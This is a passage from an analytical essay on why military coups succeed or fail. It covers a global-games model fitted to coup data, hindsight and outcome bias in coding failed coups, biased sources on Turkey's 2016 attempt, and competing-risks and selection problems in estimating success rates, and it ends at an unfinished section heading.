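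Baker and colleagues explain that this number cannot be estimated from a list of attempts and outcomes. If, for example, *b* is 1 and regimes have an average strength of 0.5, the precision of the signals affects only participation. The threshold is 0.5 and half of all attempts succeed whether the signals are precise or noisy.

| Regime strength | Outcome | Share joining, precise signals (σ = 0.01) | Share joining, noisy signals (σ = 1) |
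|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Falls | 100% | 62% |
| 0.4 | Falls | 100% | 54% |
| 0.6 | Survives | 0% | 46% |
| 0.8 | Survives | 0% | 38% |

A historian would probably describe the 0.6 regime's survival quite differently in the two cases, even though the regime is equally strong in both. With precise signals, the coup looks like a hopeless plot that nobody supported. With noisy signals, 46% of officers joined when 60% were needed, so it looks like a near miss that slightly better organisation would have turned into a victory.

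For other values of *b*, noise does move the threshold. But an analyst who knows only the outcomes can explain the change equally well by assuming that regimes are somewhat stronger or weaker on average. To estimate the noise, researchers need to know how many people joined.

### Fitting the model to real coups

Baker and colleagues used the Cline Center's data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Each observation was one country in one year. There were coup events in 839 of these country-years, and 376 of those had a successful coup. Many records lacked information on income, institutions or other country characteristics, so including these variables reduced the sample to 398 coups.

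Coups were more common in poor countries, in slow-growing economies, and under less democratic or recently established regimes. In the model, these factors raise the benefit of a coup. Regime strength was harder to explain because only years with a coup provide evidence about it. Baker and colleagues then used the fitted model to ask how history might have differed if one factor had been one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between observations.

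| Factor raised | Estimated effect on coups |
|---|---|
| Democracy | 7% fewer coups, with failures falling slightly more than successes |
| Coup-proofing | Same number of coups, but successes rise from 173 to 200 |
| Reliability of information | Almost no change in attempts or successes |

Rulers who do more coup-proofing appear to be easier to overthrow, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because rulers who are already in danger do more coup-proofing. That is plausible, and it fits better than the idea that coup-proofing backfires with De Bruin's finding that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who divide their armed forces. But it also means that this estimate doesn't show what would happen if a given ruler did more coup-proofing.

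The number of attempts stays the same in that row because, in the model, plotters attempt a coup whenever the benefit is positive, however strong the regime is. Real plotters surely consider their chances first.

Better information hardly affects the success rate, but it cuts what Baker and colleagues call coordination errors from 0.75% of coups to 0.35%. They count a coordination error only when a coup fails despite very high participation or succeeds despite very low participation, so these low rates don't show that miscoordination is rare. When everyone stays at home and a regime of strength 0.6 survives, they count that as good coordination, because nobody wasted effort on a losing coup.

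### How many failures could the officers have reversed?

The model can also be used to estimate roughly how many failed coups would have succeeded if everyone had joined, which Baker and colleagues don't do. Their simplest version, with precise signals and no country characteristics, estimates average regime strength at 0.4 and assumes a standard deviation of 1. On those figures, 27% of coups faced a regime with a strength above 1, which would have survived even if everyone had joined. Since 55% of coups failed, about half of the failures were hopeless, and the rest were against regimes that, like the 0.6 regime, would have fallen with full participation.

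This estimate depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of regime strength, so it is less useful than it looks for separating failures due to strength from those due to miscoordination. The table shows how the estimate changes if strength varies half as much or twice as much, with average strength adjusted so that the model still matches the actual success rate of 45%.

| Assumed standard deviation of strength | Failures that full participation would have reversed | Failures that nothing would have reversed |
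|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 74% |

Baker and colleagues describe the standard deviation of 1 as a normalisation, meaning a harmless choice of units. In many statistical models it would be, but here strength already has units, because it is the share of people who must join. The assumption is therefore a claim about how much regimes differ, and we can't tell from the overall success rate whether it is true.

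The benefit of a coup, *b*, poses a similar problem. An attempt shows only that *b* was positive. Its size, which sets the threshold, comes largely from another assumed standard deviation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on assumptions of this kind. Their main estimates barely changed when they added controls for region and decade or relaxed some of their assumptions about which factors affect strength, but they kept both standard deviations at 1 in those checks.

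### Measuring participation

To estimate how noisy officers' signals are, Baker and colleagues needed data on participation, which hardly any coup dataset records. They relied on two labels instead, treating coups labelled conspiratorial as "weak", with under 10% of potential participants joining, and those labelled popular as "strong", with over 90%. They placed the remaining 559 coups, two-thirds of the total, in between.

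All 198 of the weak coups failed, but this may follow from how they were classified, so it is not necessarily strong evidence that participation decides coups. The Cline Center describes its conspiracies as "thwarted". If these are the events that Baker and colleagues classed as weak, they failed by definition, and nobody knows how many officers would have joined if the coups had gone ahead. Excluding the weak coups raises the success rate in the data from 45% to 59%.

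The strong category, in which 71 of 82 coups succeeded, is doubtful for a different reason. The label "popular" describes public support, and a huge crowd in the capital doesn't show that nine officers in ten had joined. A coup with neither label may just be poorly documented.

With these labels, and before adding country characteristics, Baker and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.02. Officers' errors would be about as large as the differences between regimes, so an officer would know rather little about his own regime's strength. The full estimates also suggest that signals became noisier over the decades, but that trend is no longer statistically significant when Baker and colleagues define weak and strong more loosely, for example as below 20% and above 80%. The noise estimate is therefore much less reliable than the finding that coups are more common in poor countries.

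### Do people reason this way?

The threshold depends on officers reasoning through many steps about what other officers will think. However, Baker and colleagues cite laboratory tests by Heinemann (2024) that found only limited support for the model's predictions about how people coordinate. They also cite experiments on regime change by Helland and colleagues (2021), in which behaviour often fit better with *k-level reasoning*, a theory that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do.

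Suppose each officer stops after one step of reasoning and assumes that half of the others will join. He will then join whenever the regime's strength is below 0.5, whatever the benefit. If the benefit, *b*, is 3, a regime of strength 0.6 survives because nobody joins. The global game predicts that everyone would join and the regime would fall. An analyst who trusted the global game would therefore conclude from the failed coup that the regime's strength was above 0.75, when the coup failed because of the officers' limited reasoning.

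## Hindsight and biased sources in accounts of failed coups

Nearly everyone who explains a failed coup already knows it failed, and many of the sources had something to gain from their version of events. Both problems can make the failure look more avoidable than it was.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgement in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more foreseeable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Suppose plotters have good evidence that the garrison is 70% likely to join them, but it stays loyal. A historian with hindsight bias thinks they should have known it would. A historian with outcome bias may accept the 70% figure and still call relying on the garrison a blunder, though the same choice would have looked bold if it had worked.

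### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) gave people a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some readers saw only the description and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others read the same description with one of the four outcomes added as the true result. Each group got a different outcome, so most of these readers were given a false one.

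Readers who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, up from 21% among those told no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them readers rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

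Readers' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. The same bias could affect researchers who code whether a coup plot leaked. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a warning signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure before it. Rumours of a coup circulated in Turkey for months before July 2016, and the general staff publicly denied them that March. If no one had attempted a coup in July, hardly anyone would now call those rumours a warning.

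Some of the change may be reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledges, because an outcome is evidence. A coup's failure suggests that the defender was fairly strong. But when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. When asked to guess what uninformed readers had said, they guessed 8.7 points too high. The competence standard for mistakes requires coders to make the same kind of guess when they judge what the plotters could have foreseen.

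Replications of the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect, which FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists as 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, though pooling all the study's comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is so similar to the Brazilian one that both may describe the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size varies too much to correct a historian's judgement by subtracting 10.8 points.

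### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds in order to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

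Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, though they had shown the bias too.

In a later experiment, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Students thought less of him for taking the $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off. Critics may likewise judge failed plotters more harshly when they imagine that a rejected plan would have succeeded. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the original medical experiment with 692 people and again found outcome bias.

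Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. This applies to many coups, because the surviving record may be two lines in a newspaper. But a coder who infers that plotters were incompetent because they failed can't then use their incompetence to explain the failure. When Laqueur calls the Zambian plot of 1980 "amateurish", a coder needs to know whether he had any evidence for this besides the plot's discovery.

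### Preventable deaths in hospitals

Nobody seems to have measured how well coders agree on whether a coup's failure was avoidable. Doctors have studied a similar question about hospital deaths.

Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, had physicians read the records of patients who died at seven American veterans' hospitals and judge whether optimal care would have prevented each death. The physicians rated about 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, but they often disagreed about which ones. Across 383 reviews of 111 deaths, the reliability of a rating was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the deaths, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and from chance.

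The physicians also estimated that only about 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived for at least three months in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal. Many of the others were so ill that better care would have prolonged their lives very little.

Part of the fall from 6% to 0.5% comes from a statistical correction for the reviewers' disagreement. This correction matters when the thing being counted is rare. For example, a coder might recognise 80% of fatal mistakes but also wrongly find one in 20% of the failed coups that had none. If 10 of 100 failed coups had a fatal mistake, the coder would report 26 avoidable failures, 18 of them false. If 80 had one, the coder would report 68. Unreliable coding can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, depending on how common fatal mistakes are.

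Later studies of hospital deaths found similar disagreement. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Agreement about whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a death before it could confidently punish anyone for it. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each of 480 deaths. Deaths classed by the analysis as "possibly preventable" still had a 50% chance of getting the lowest rating from any one physician.

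Ketola et al. (2025) found the same pattern in a Finnish hospital. Reviewers considered 4.7% of 253 deaths potentially or likely preventable, but half of those patients had another condition that would have killed them within months. Of the patients whose deaths were likely preventable, only one would probably have lived more than three months.

A coder who calls a coup's failure avoidable should also say how long the coup would have lasted without the mistake. The Sudanese invaders of 1976 might have caught the president if his plane had landed on time, but still have lost to the army outside Khartoum two days later. Their failure counts as avoidable if the coder asks only whether they would have caught him, but it may not under the usual rule for success, which requires holding power for seven days.

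The hospital figures can't show how many coup failures were avoidable. Doctors know far more about the prospects of an 80-year-old with heart failure than anyone knows about those of a new junta. Doctors also have training and full medical records, so people coding coups will probably agree with one another less than doctors do. Even good agreement wouldn't rule out hindsight bias, because the reviewers all knew the patient had died and could all have made the same error.

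Motives may bias even doctors' judgments. A critic writing for APSF (2001), an anaesthesia safety foundation, suspected that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not as bad as people said. People who describe failed coups often have much stronger motives to slant their accounts.

### Who tells the story of a failed coup

The government that survived usually gives the first full account. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, argue that a failed coup reveals a leader's opponents and provides a pretext for removing them, along with people who had nothing to do with it. A government that wants a purge has reason to describe the plot as large and well organised. It may also present a lucky discovery as good intelligence work, to look vigilant and discourage future plotters.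 Or it may credit loyal troops with a success that came from a leak, to protect an informer. These motives bias the coding in different directions, so no single correction can remove their effect.

The sources' motives seem to have shaped how they describe the Turkish plotters' competence. The government blames the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who lived in the United States. *July 15 Revisited*, by SETA, a think tank close to the government, calls the coup seemingly "destined for success" and stresses public defiance and political leadership. The defenders look more heroic if the plot was formidable. *July 15 A Genuine Attempt for a Synthetic Coup* (2020), by the Alliance for Shared Values, an American group linked to Gülen's movement, describes an attempt of "remarkable incompetence", which makes it easier to doubt that the plot was real.

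Counting how many sources agree doesn't solve this. Mahmut Cengiz's *The Unresolved Puzzle of Türkiye’s Most Contested Coup Attempt* (HSToday) lists nine Turkish books about the coup attempt published within four months of it. Most early books told much the same story of a centrally planned Gülenist operation and heroic civilians, and the authorities prosecuted journalists who explored other versions, so nine such books provide much less evidence than nine independent accounts would.

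Plotters also have reasons to distort their accounts. One who escapes abroad can blame an informer and keep claiming that the army supported him, which is less embarrassing than admitting that nobody joined. Such accounts would exaggerate the role of leaks. A plotter on trial is better off denying that he knew there was a coup. Many of the Turkish defendants said they thought they were responding to a terrorist threat. This may well be true of some, since their commanders could have lied to them, but the testimony is a poor guide to how many soldiers willingly supported the coup. A coder would need to know that number to judge miscoordination.

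Trial records are detailed, but prosecutors compile evidence to prove who planned what, and they have little reason to investigate whether a better-timed attempt would have won. In Turkey, the two men who had handled the tip-off, chief of the general staff Hulusi Akar and intelligence chief Hakan Fidan, declined to appear before the parliamentary commission on the coup and were absent from the trials. War on the Rocks reported a year after the coup that nobody had explained what happened between the tip at 2:45 pm and the first moves in Istanbul after 9 pm. The record is therefore weakest on what the defender did with the tip-off.

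### Was the Turkish coup staged?

The gap encouraged a theory that the Turkish government had staged the coup. Three former members of the Turkish armed forces, Mustafa Kirisci, Ibrahim Kocaman and Murat Balci, defended a version of it in *Rethinking the Narrative of Turkey's July 15 Events* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). They treat the plotters' blunders as evidence of an intelligence operation. The plotters allegedly bombed parliament, which alienated the public, and closed the Bosphorus Bridge in only one direction. More than 40 court cases have not produced a written plan, whereas the plotters of 1980 made 12 copies of theirs. The government also dismissed over 2,700 judges overnight, which suggests it had a list ready. Alliance for Shared Values (2017) had made a similar argument, that events which made no sense as a coup must have been staged.

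In Small Wars Journal, Powell and Ben Hammou make two persuasive points against the theory that the government faked the coup. Blunders are common in coups, and the lack of a written plan is not surprising because Luttwak's coup handbook tells plotters to communicate only by word of mouth. A government willing to kill its own citizens for a fake coup could surely have forged a plan.

The blunders are evidence of staging only to the extent that they are more common in staged coups than in genuine failed ones, so they would be strong evidence only if genuine plotters rarely made them. Suppose 90% of staged coups and 70% of genuine failed ones contain blunders like these. Someone who gave the staging theory a 5% chance before considering the blunders should raise it only to about 6%.

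Powell and Ben Hammou also argue that a fake coup would have needed scores of soldiers willing to risk death or life imprisonment. This is less convincing, because soldiers who thought they were fighting terrorists would not have known they were taking part in a fake coup. But it is hard to see how the officers who seized their own chief of staff could have thought they were fighting terrorists.

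The list of judges is better evidence that the government wanted a purge than that it staged the coup. Powell and Ben Hammou describe two other possibilities. Leaders sometimes let a real plot go ahead to catch the conspirators in the act. One can also accept that the coup was real but doubt the government's account of the deaths, the participants and Gülen's role. Jenkins, in *Post-Putsch Narratives and Turkey’s Curious Coup*, similarly thinks Gülenists may have been involved but sees problems with the claim that the plot was purely theirs.

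A genuine attempt is the most likely of these explanations, but the half-closed bridge is compatible with all three, and the coding depends on which is correct. If the government staged the coup, it wasn't a coup attempt and none of the four labels applies. If the government knew about a real plot and let it run, the defender was better prepared than it looked, and the blunders may have made no difference. If the plotters were rushing because of a leak, the defender partly caused some of the blunders.

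### Disagreement about which events were coups

Researchers also disagree about which events were coups in the first place. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* rechecked Powell and Thyne's cases under a narrower definition, which requires at least one plotter to be a current member of the military or security forces. It sets out four grounds for rejecting a failed coup:

- nobody took concrete action against the leader;
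- the target was not the country's real leader;
- the plotters had already defected and started a rebellion;
- the event didn't happen, happened in another country, or involved only armed civilians.

The recoding also rejected two cases coded as successful coups, the French-led overthrow of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic in 1979 and the fall of Mohammad Najibullah in Afghanistan in 1992, because the men who led the winning side had defected earlier. Powell and Thyne had counted the Bokassa case despite their rule excluding foreign armies.

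Powell and Thyne recorded a failed coup in Madagascar in July 1992, but Powell and colleagues have since concluded that this record was probably based on mistaken early reports, because later reports attributed the event to people outside the state. The probable error also affected an earlier study, which had found that failed coups roughly double an autocracy's chance of becoming democratic within three years. Madagascar was one of only 13 such transitions in its data.

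The recoding also marks a coup as "staged" if the leader is the only source of evidence for it and opponents accuse the leader of orchestrating it. Users can leave these cases out, though the rule can't prove that any of them was fake. The rule would also miss a staged coup that left other evidence, such as tanks in the streets.

Coders will probably agree even less about causes, which depend on what would have happened otherwise. The doubtful cases could also bias the results. A leader who invents a coup has to explain why it failed, and can conveniently credit vigilant security services. Including invented coups would then make leaks look more common than they are. A dataset on causes should record who supplied the evidence for each label, and researchers should check whether their results change when they drop the labels that rely only on the government's account.

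### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed. Baron and Hershey's students were swayed by outcomes even when they knew that outcomes shouldn't count. Using more coders reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a bias they share. Hiding each coder's answers from the others, as the Finnish hospital did with its second reviewers, stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove hindsight bias.

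Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, note that some debiasing strategies have worked in other fields. The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome. Fischhoff hid it from his comparison groups, so their answers show what people think when they don't know what happened.

Researchers could test for hindsight bias by describing each coup's plan, the forces on each side and what the plotters knew, with the names changed and the result left out. One group of coders would estimate the chance of success and mark any mistakes. A second group would do the same after being told the outcome. If the second group found more mistakes in failed coups, the difference would measure how much knowing the outcome had affected the labels. The sample should include successful coups so that coders can't assume every plot failed.

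Hiding a coup's outcome from coders would be hard, because many would recognise a case such as Turkey in 2016 even with the names changed. To avoid this problem, Fischhoff chose events that few readers knew. Whoever writes the descriptions also knows the outcome, and may include a detail such as a wrong turn because it later seemed important. Documents written before the coup would help, but plotters who follow Luttwak's advice leave few of them.

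Forecasts avoid hindsight because they are made before the outcome is known. Powell and Ben Hammou mention that Andy Beger and Mike Ward's forecasts ranked Turkey 11th among countries likely to have a failed coup in 2016. This ranking is good evidence that the attempt was less of an anomaly than the staging theory implies. But a forecast for a whole country can't show whether a particular group of plotters made avoidable mistakes.

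## What success and failure records can identify

Even if researchers overcame hindsight and biased sources, and correctly labelled every failed coup with whatever stopped it first, they couldn't tell from the labels how often coups would succeed if plotters made no errors. When a plot leaks, the coup usually ends before anyone finds out whether the army would have defeated it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 coup attempts, 50 succeed, 20 fail because of leaks, 15 fail because of execution mistakes, and the defender defeats the other 15 even though they had no leaks or mistakes. How many would succeed if there were no leaks or mistakes in any of the 100?

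Without leaks and mistakes, the 50 successful coups would presumably still succeed and the 15 beaten ones would still lose, so the overall success rate would depend on the other 35. We can't tell from the labels how those 35 would have ended. If they had done as well as the 65 attempts that got past leaks and mistakes, of which 50 won, the overall rate would be 77%. If the defender had beaten all 35, it would stay at 50%, and if the defender had beaten none of them, it would be 85%.

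The range widens as errors account for more of the failures. If leaks and mistakes had stopped 45 attempts and the defender had beaten only five, error-free plotters could succeed anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. A history full of blunders contains very few tests of what defenders can do against careful plotters, so it doesn't show that careful plotters would nearly always win.

The range is even wider in the Cline Center's data. Counting the 281 conspiracies as failures gives a success rate of 41%. If all of them would have succeeded without early discovery, the rate would be 65%. The dataset doesn't record why attempts failed, so all 408 failed attempts might also have succeeded without errors. The success rate for error-free plotters could therefore be anything from 41% to 100%.

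### Tsiatis's theorem

Statisticians call this the *competing-risks problem*, and they encountered it in studies of death. A researcher records when animals exposed to two diseases died and which disease killed each one. The researcher wants to know how long animals would live if one disease disappeared. But if an animal dies of the first disease at age five, the researcher can't observe when the second would have killed it.

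Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that even perfect records of this kind are not enough to answer the question without a further assumption about how the risks are related. Researchers usually assume that the risks are independent, but they can't test this with the records, because however closely the real risks are linked, some set of independent risks would have produced the same data.

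Formally, let Y₁ be the age at which an animal would die if the first disease were the only risk, and Y₂ the same for the second. The researcher sees only the smaller of the two, and which one it was. From many animals, this gives the *crude* survival functions:

Q₁(t) = P(Y₁ > t and Y₁ < Y₂)

Q₂(t) = P(Y₂ > t and Y₂ < Y₁)

Q₁(t) is the chance that an animal lives past age t and then dies of the first disease. The researcher wants the *net* survival function, H₁(t) = P(Y₁ > t), which is the chance of living past age t if the first disease were the only one.

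Both come from the joint function H(t₁, t₂) = P(Y₁ > t₁ and Y₂ > t₂). Tsiatis's first theorem is that the slope of Q₁ at age t equals the slope of H in the direction of t₁, at the point where t₁ and t₂ both equal t. The data therefore describe H only where the two ages are equal. The net function is H(t, 0), where the second age is zero, and many joint functions that agree along the line of equal ages give different net functions.

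The second theorem constructs the independent risks that fit any set of crude functions:

H₁\*(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ Q₁′(x) / [Q₁(x) + Q₂(x)] dx )

The negative of the fraction is the rate at which the first disease kills animals still alive at age x. A matching formula gives H₂\*. Tsiatis points out that a model with independent risks can always fit the data, so the fits that had often pleased researchers are no evidence of independence.

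The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the true joint function is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂). If only the first disease existed, 37% of animals would live past age 10, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with flawless data.

The same problem arises for coups, with obstacles in place of diseases. Let E mean that a leak or mistake stops the attempt, and D that the defender would beat it even without one. The success rate for error-free attempts is:

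P(not D) = P(not D and not E) + P(not D and E)

The first term is the success rate in the records, 0.50. The second is the share of attempts that failed because of plotter errors but that the defender would not have stopped. The labels only limit this share to between 0 and 0.35.

### Are the risks independent?

The 77% figure holds only if leaks and mistakes are unrelated to how the fight would have gone, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A strong defender has informers and makes plotters hurry, so the attempts that leak or go wrong may be mostly those that would have lost anyway. On the other hand, a plot with many members is harder to keep secret but also harder to beat. The table shows one invented example of each pattern, on the assumption that within each row the attempts stopped by errors would have done as well as the others.

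| Attempts | Stopped by errors | Beaten | Succeeded | Would succeed without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against weak defenders | 5 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 50 against strong defenders | 30 | 15 | 5 | 12.5 |
| **All 100** | 35 | 15 | 50 | **62.5** |
| 50 by small groups | 5 | 15 | 30 | 33 |
| 50 by large groups | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| **All 100** | 35 | 15 | 50 | **83** |

The totals are the same in both cases, but error-free plotters would win 62.5% of the time in the first and 83% in the second. The first case seems somewhat more likely for coups, since rulers build intelligence services and loyal guards together. If so, error-free plotters would win less than 77% of the 100 imaginary attempts, though nobody has measured how strong the link between intelligence services and loyal guards is.

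The calculation also assumes that plotters could avoid errors without changing anything else. In practice, they might avoid leaks by recruiting fewer officers, and then lose fights they would otherwise have won. The success rate could even fall below 50%. The 50% to 85% range applies only to plotters who avoid leaks and blunders while keeping the same support.

### Plotters choose their targets

These records cover only attempted coups. Plotters who expect to fail usually don't try, so the regimes in the records are not a random sample. This distortion, called *selection*, makes defenders look weaker and plotters' mistakes look more important than they are.

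Suppose half of all regimes are weak and half are strong. An attempt without errors has a 90% chance of success against a weak regime and a 10% chance against a strong one. Errors ruin 30% of attempts against either kind. The table compares plotters who choose targets at random with plotters who mostly choose weak ones.

| Per 100 attempts | Random targets | Mostly weak targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts against weak regimes | 50 | 90 |
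| Attempts against strong regimes | 50 | 10 |
| Failures caused by errors | 30 | 30 |
| Failures caused by the defender | 35 | 13 |
| Successes | 35 | 57 |
| Share of failures caused by errors | 46% | 70% |
| Success rate without errors | 50% | 82% |

The plotters are equally error-prone in both columns, but when they pick their targets, errors cause 70% of the failures instead of 46%. A historian who labelled every failure correctly might therefore conclude that careful plotters could take over most countries, when they could take over only about half.

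Selection also makes it harder to measure how much the defender matters. Suppose careful plotters have a 90% chance of success against a weak regime and 50% against a strong one, while clumsy plotters have 50% and 10%. If there are equal numbers of each and nobody attempts a coup with less than an even chance, the clumsy plotters never attack strong regimes. The recorded success rate is then 70% against weak regimes and 50% against strong ones, a difference of only 20 points, even though facing a strong regime lowers every plotter's chance by 40 points.

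Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire is a good example of a defender who hardly appears in lists of coup attempts. According to Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), Mobutu took power in a coup in 1965 and at first tried to build a professional army. In October 1966 the high command pressed him into dismissing his prime minister, and he began to fear a coup. He responded by creating rival forces, including a presidential division, a civil guard and several separate brigades. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on two measures of how far rulers had divided their armed forces. Mobutu stayed in power for over thirty years, and Powell concludes that these forces deterred potential plotters from attempting a coup.

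A researcher who studies only attempts would learn almost nothing from Zaire. A low number of coups also does not show that a country was safe. Powell cites a 2003 study by the political scientists Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, which found that states tend to protect themselves against coups when the risk is high. A country may therefore have few coups either because hardly anyone wants one or because its ruler has responded to a high risk by making them too dangerous.

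Past failures can deter plotters too. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, a theoretical article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. When a regime survives an attempt, everyone learns that it is fairly strong. Officers may then not try again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay out. The records could therefore show only one failed attempt against a strong regime.

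### How well do plotters judge their chances?

If plotters consistently avoided strong defenders, defences that make coups fail should also make attempts rarer. Powell tested both effects with a *selection model*, which estimates two equations together. The first predicts whether a country has a coup attempt in a given year. The second predicts whether the attempt succeeds, allowing for the fact that attempts don't occur at random. The main version covers about 5,000 country-years between 1961 and 2008, with an attempt in 231 of them.

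| Factor, raised from the 20th to the 80th percentile | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls (amount not given) |
| Counterbalancing with rival forces | No significant change | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Number of forces able to fight on the ground | No significant change | Falls from 77% to 22% |

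Money seems to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup. Rival forces make coups much less likely to succeed, but apparently don't deter plotters. De Bruin reached the same conclusion about rival forces with different data. This is a problem for the selection argument, because if a fall in the chance of success from 77% to 22% doesn't deter plotters, they either judge their chances badly or don't care much about them.

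There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. First, the effects of rival forces on success are significant only at the 10% level, and the samples are small, with 83 attempts for counterbalancing and 141 for the number of forces. Second, rulers build rival forces when they are in danger. The danger would increase attempts and the forces might reduce them, so the two effects could cancel out. Powell's journal article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and describes both higher military resources and rival forces as effective deterrents of coup activity.

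*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024) offers more encouraging evidence for selection. Coup attempts are far more common in some types of regime than in others, but they succeed about equally often in all of them. The attempt rates below are Qi's counts of coups divided by the number of country-years.

| Type of regime | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |
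| Personalist (one dominant leader) | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant-party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

This pattern would appear if plotters everywhere waited for reasonable odds and good opportunities arose more often in military regimes. But officers in military regimes might want power more often, even if those regimes are no easier to overthrow. That would produce the same table without plotters deciding when to act based on the regime's strength.

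Qi argues that plotters need at least a 50% chance of success to attempt a coup, assuming they would gain about as much from success as they would lose from failure. The average success rate of 49.9% is closer to evidence against this claim than for it. If nobody attempted a coup with less than an even chance, and everyone judged the odds correctly, the average could be 50% only if practically every attempt had an even chance. Many plotters must have accepted worse odds or overestimated their chances.

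An officer who expects to lose his job or his life anyway has less to lose from a failed coup, so he has good reason to accept worse odds. Qi mentions Idi Amin, who overthrew the Ugandan president Milton Obote in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command. War may have a similar effect. *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War* found that civil war makes coup attempts more likely but less likely to succeed, and that the risk of an attempt is much higher when the rebels are strong enough to threaten the government. About a quarter of all attempts take place during civil wars.

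Qi's selection model estimates a correlation of 0.71 between the unmeasured factors that lead to attempts and those that lead to success. Selection would produce a positive correlation, since plotters should act on advantages that researchers can't see. But the p-value is 0.445, so an estimate this far from zero could easily arise by chance, and the model doesn't settle the question.

The model also needs a variable that affects whether plotters attempt a coup but not whether they succeed. Qi uses the number of previous coups. This choice is doubtful because Singh found that coups succeed more often where earlier ones did, and *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* explains how a past failure could discourage officers from joining the next attempt. Without a suitable variable, the estimated correlation depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the unmeasured factors.

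### Fewer attempts, similar success

Coup attempts have become less common since the 1960s. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016) quotes Powell and Thyne's description of the trend. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in both 1963 and 1966, and rose again for shorter periods in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

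The second half of the blog's title is less well supported. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, but if the true success rate were 50%, 12 or more would succeed by chance about one time in eight. Baker and colleagues, whose data go up to 2021, describe success rates as comparatively stable and the decline in attempts as modest.

Selection could explain both trends. If half the regimes that plotters used to attack became too strong to overthrow, and plotters noticed and left them alone, attempts would fall by half. The success rate would stay the same, even though defenders had become much stronger on average.

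But the number of attempts would also fall if fewer officers wanted power. Baker and colleagues list weaker incentives, stronger regimes, and changes in information or in how plotters coordinate as possible explanations. Their model can't test whether attempts also depend on the regime's strength, because it assumes that they depend only on the benefits of a coup. A stable success rate is therefore poor evidence either that defenders have stayed equally strong or that they have become stronger.

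### Designs that would narrow the range

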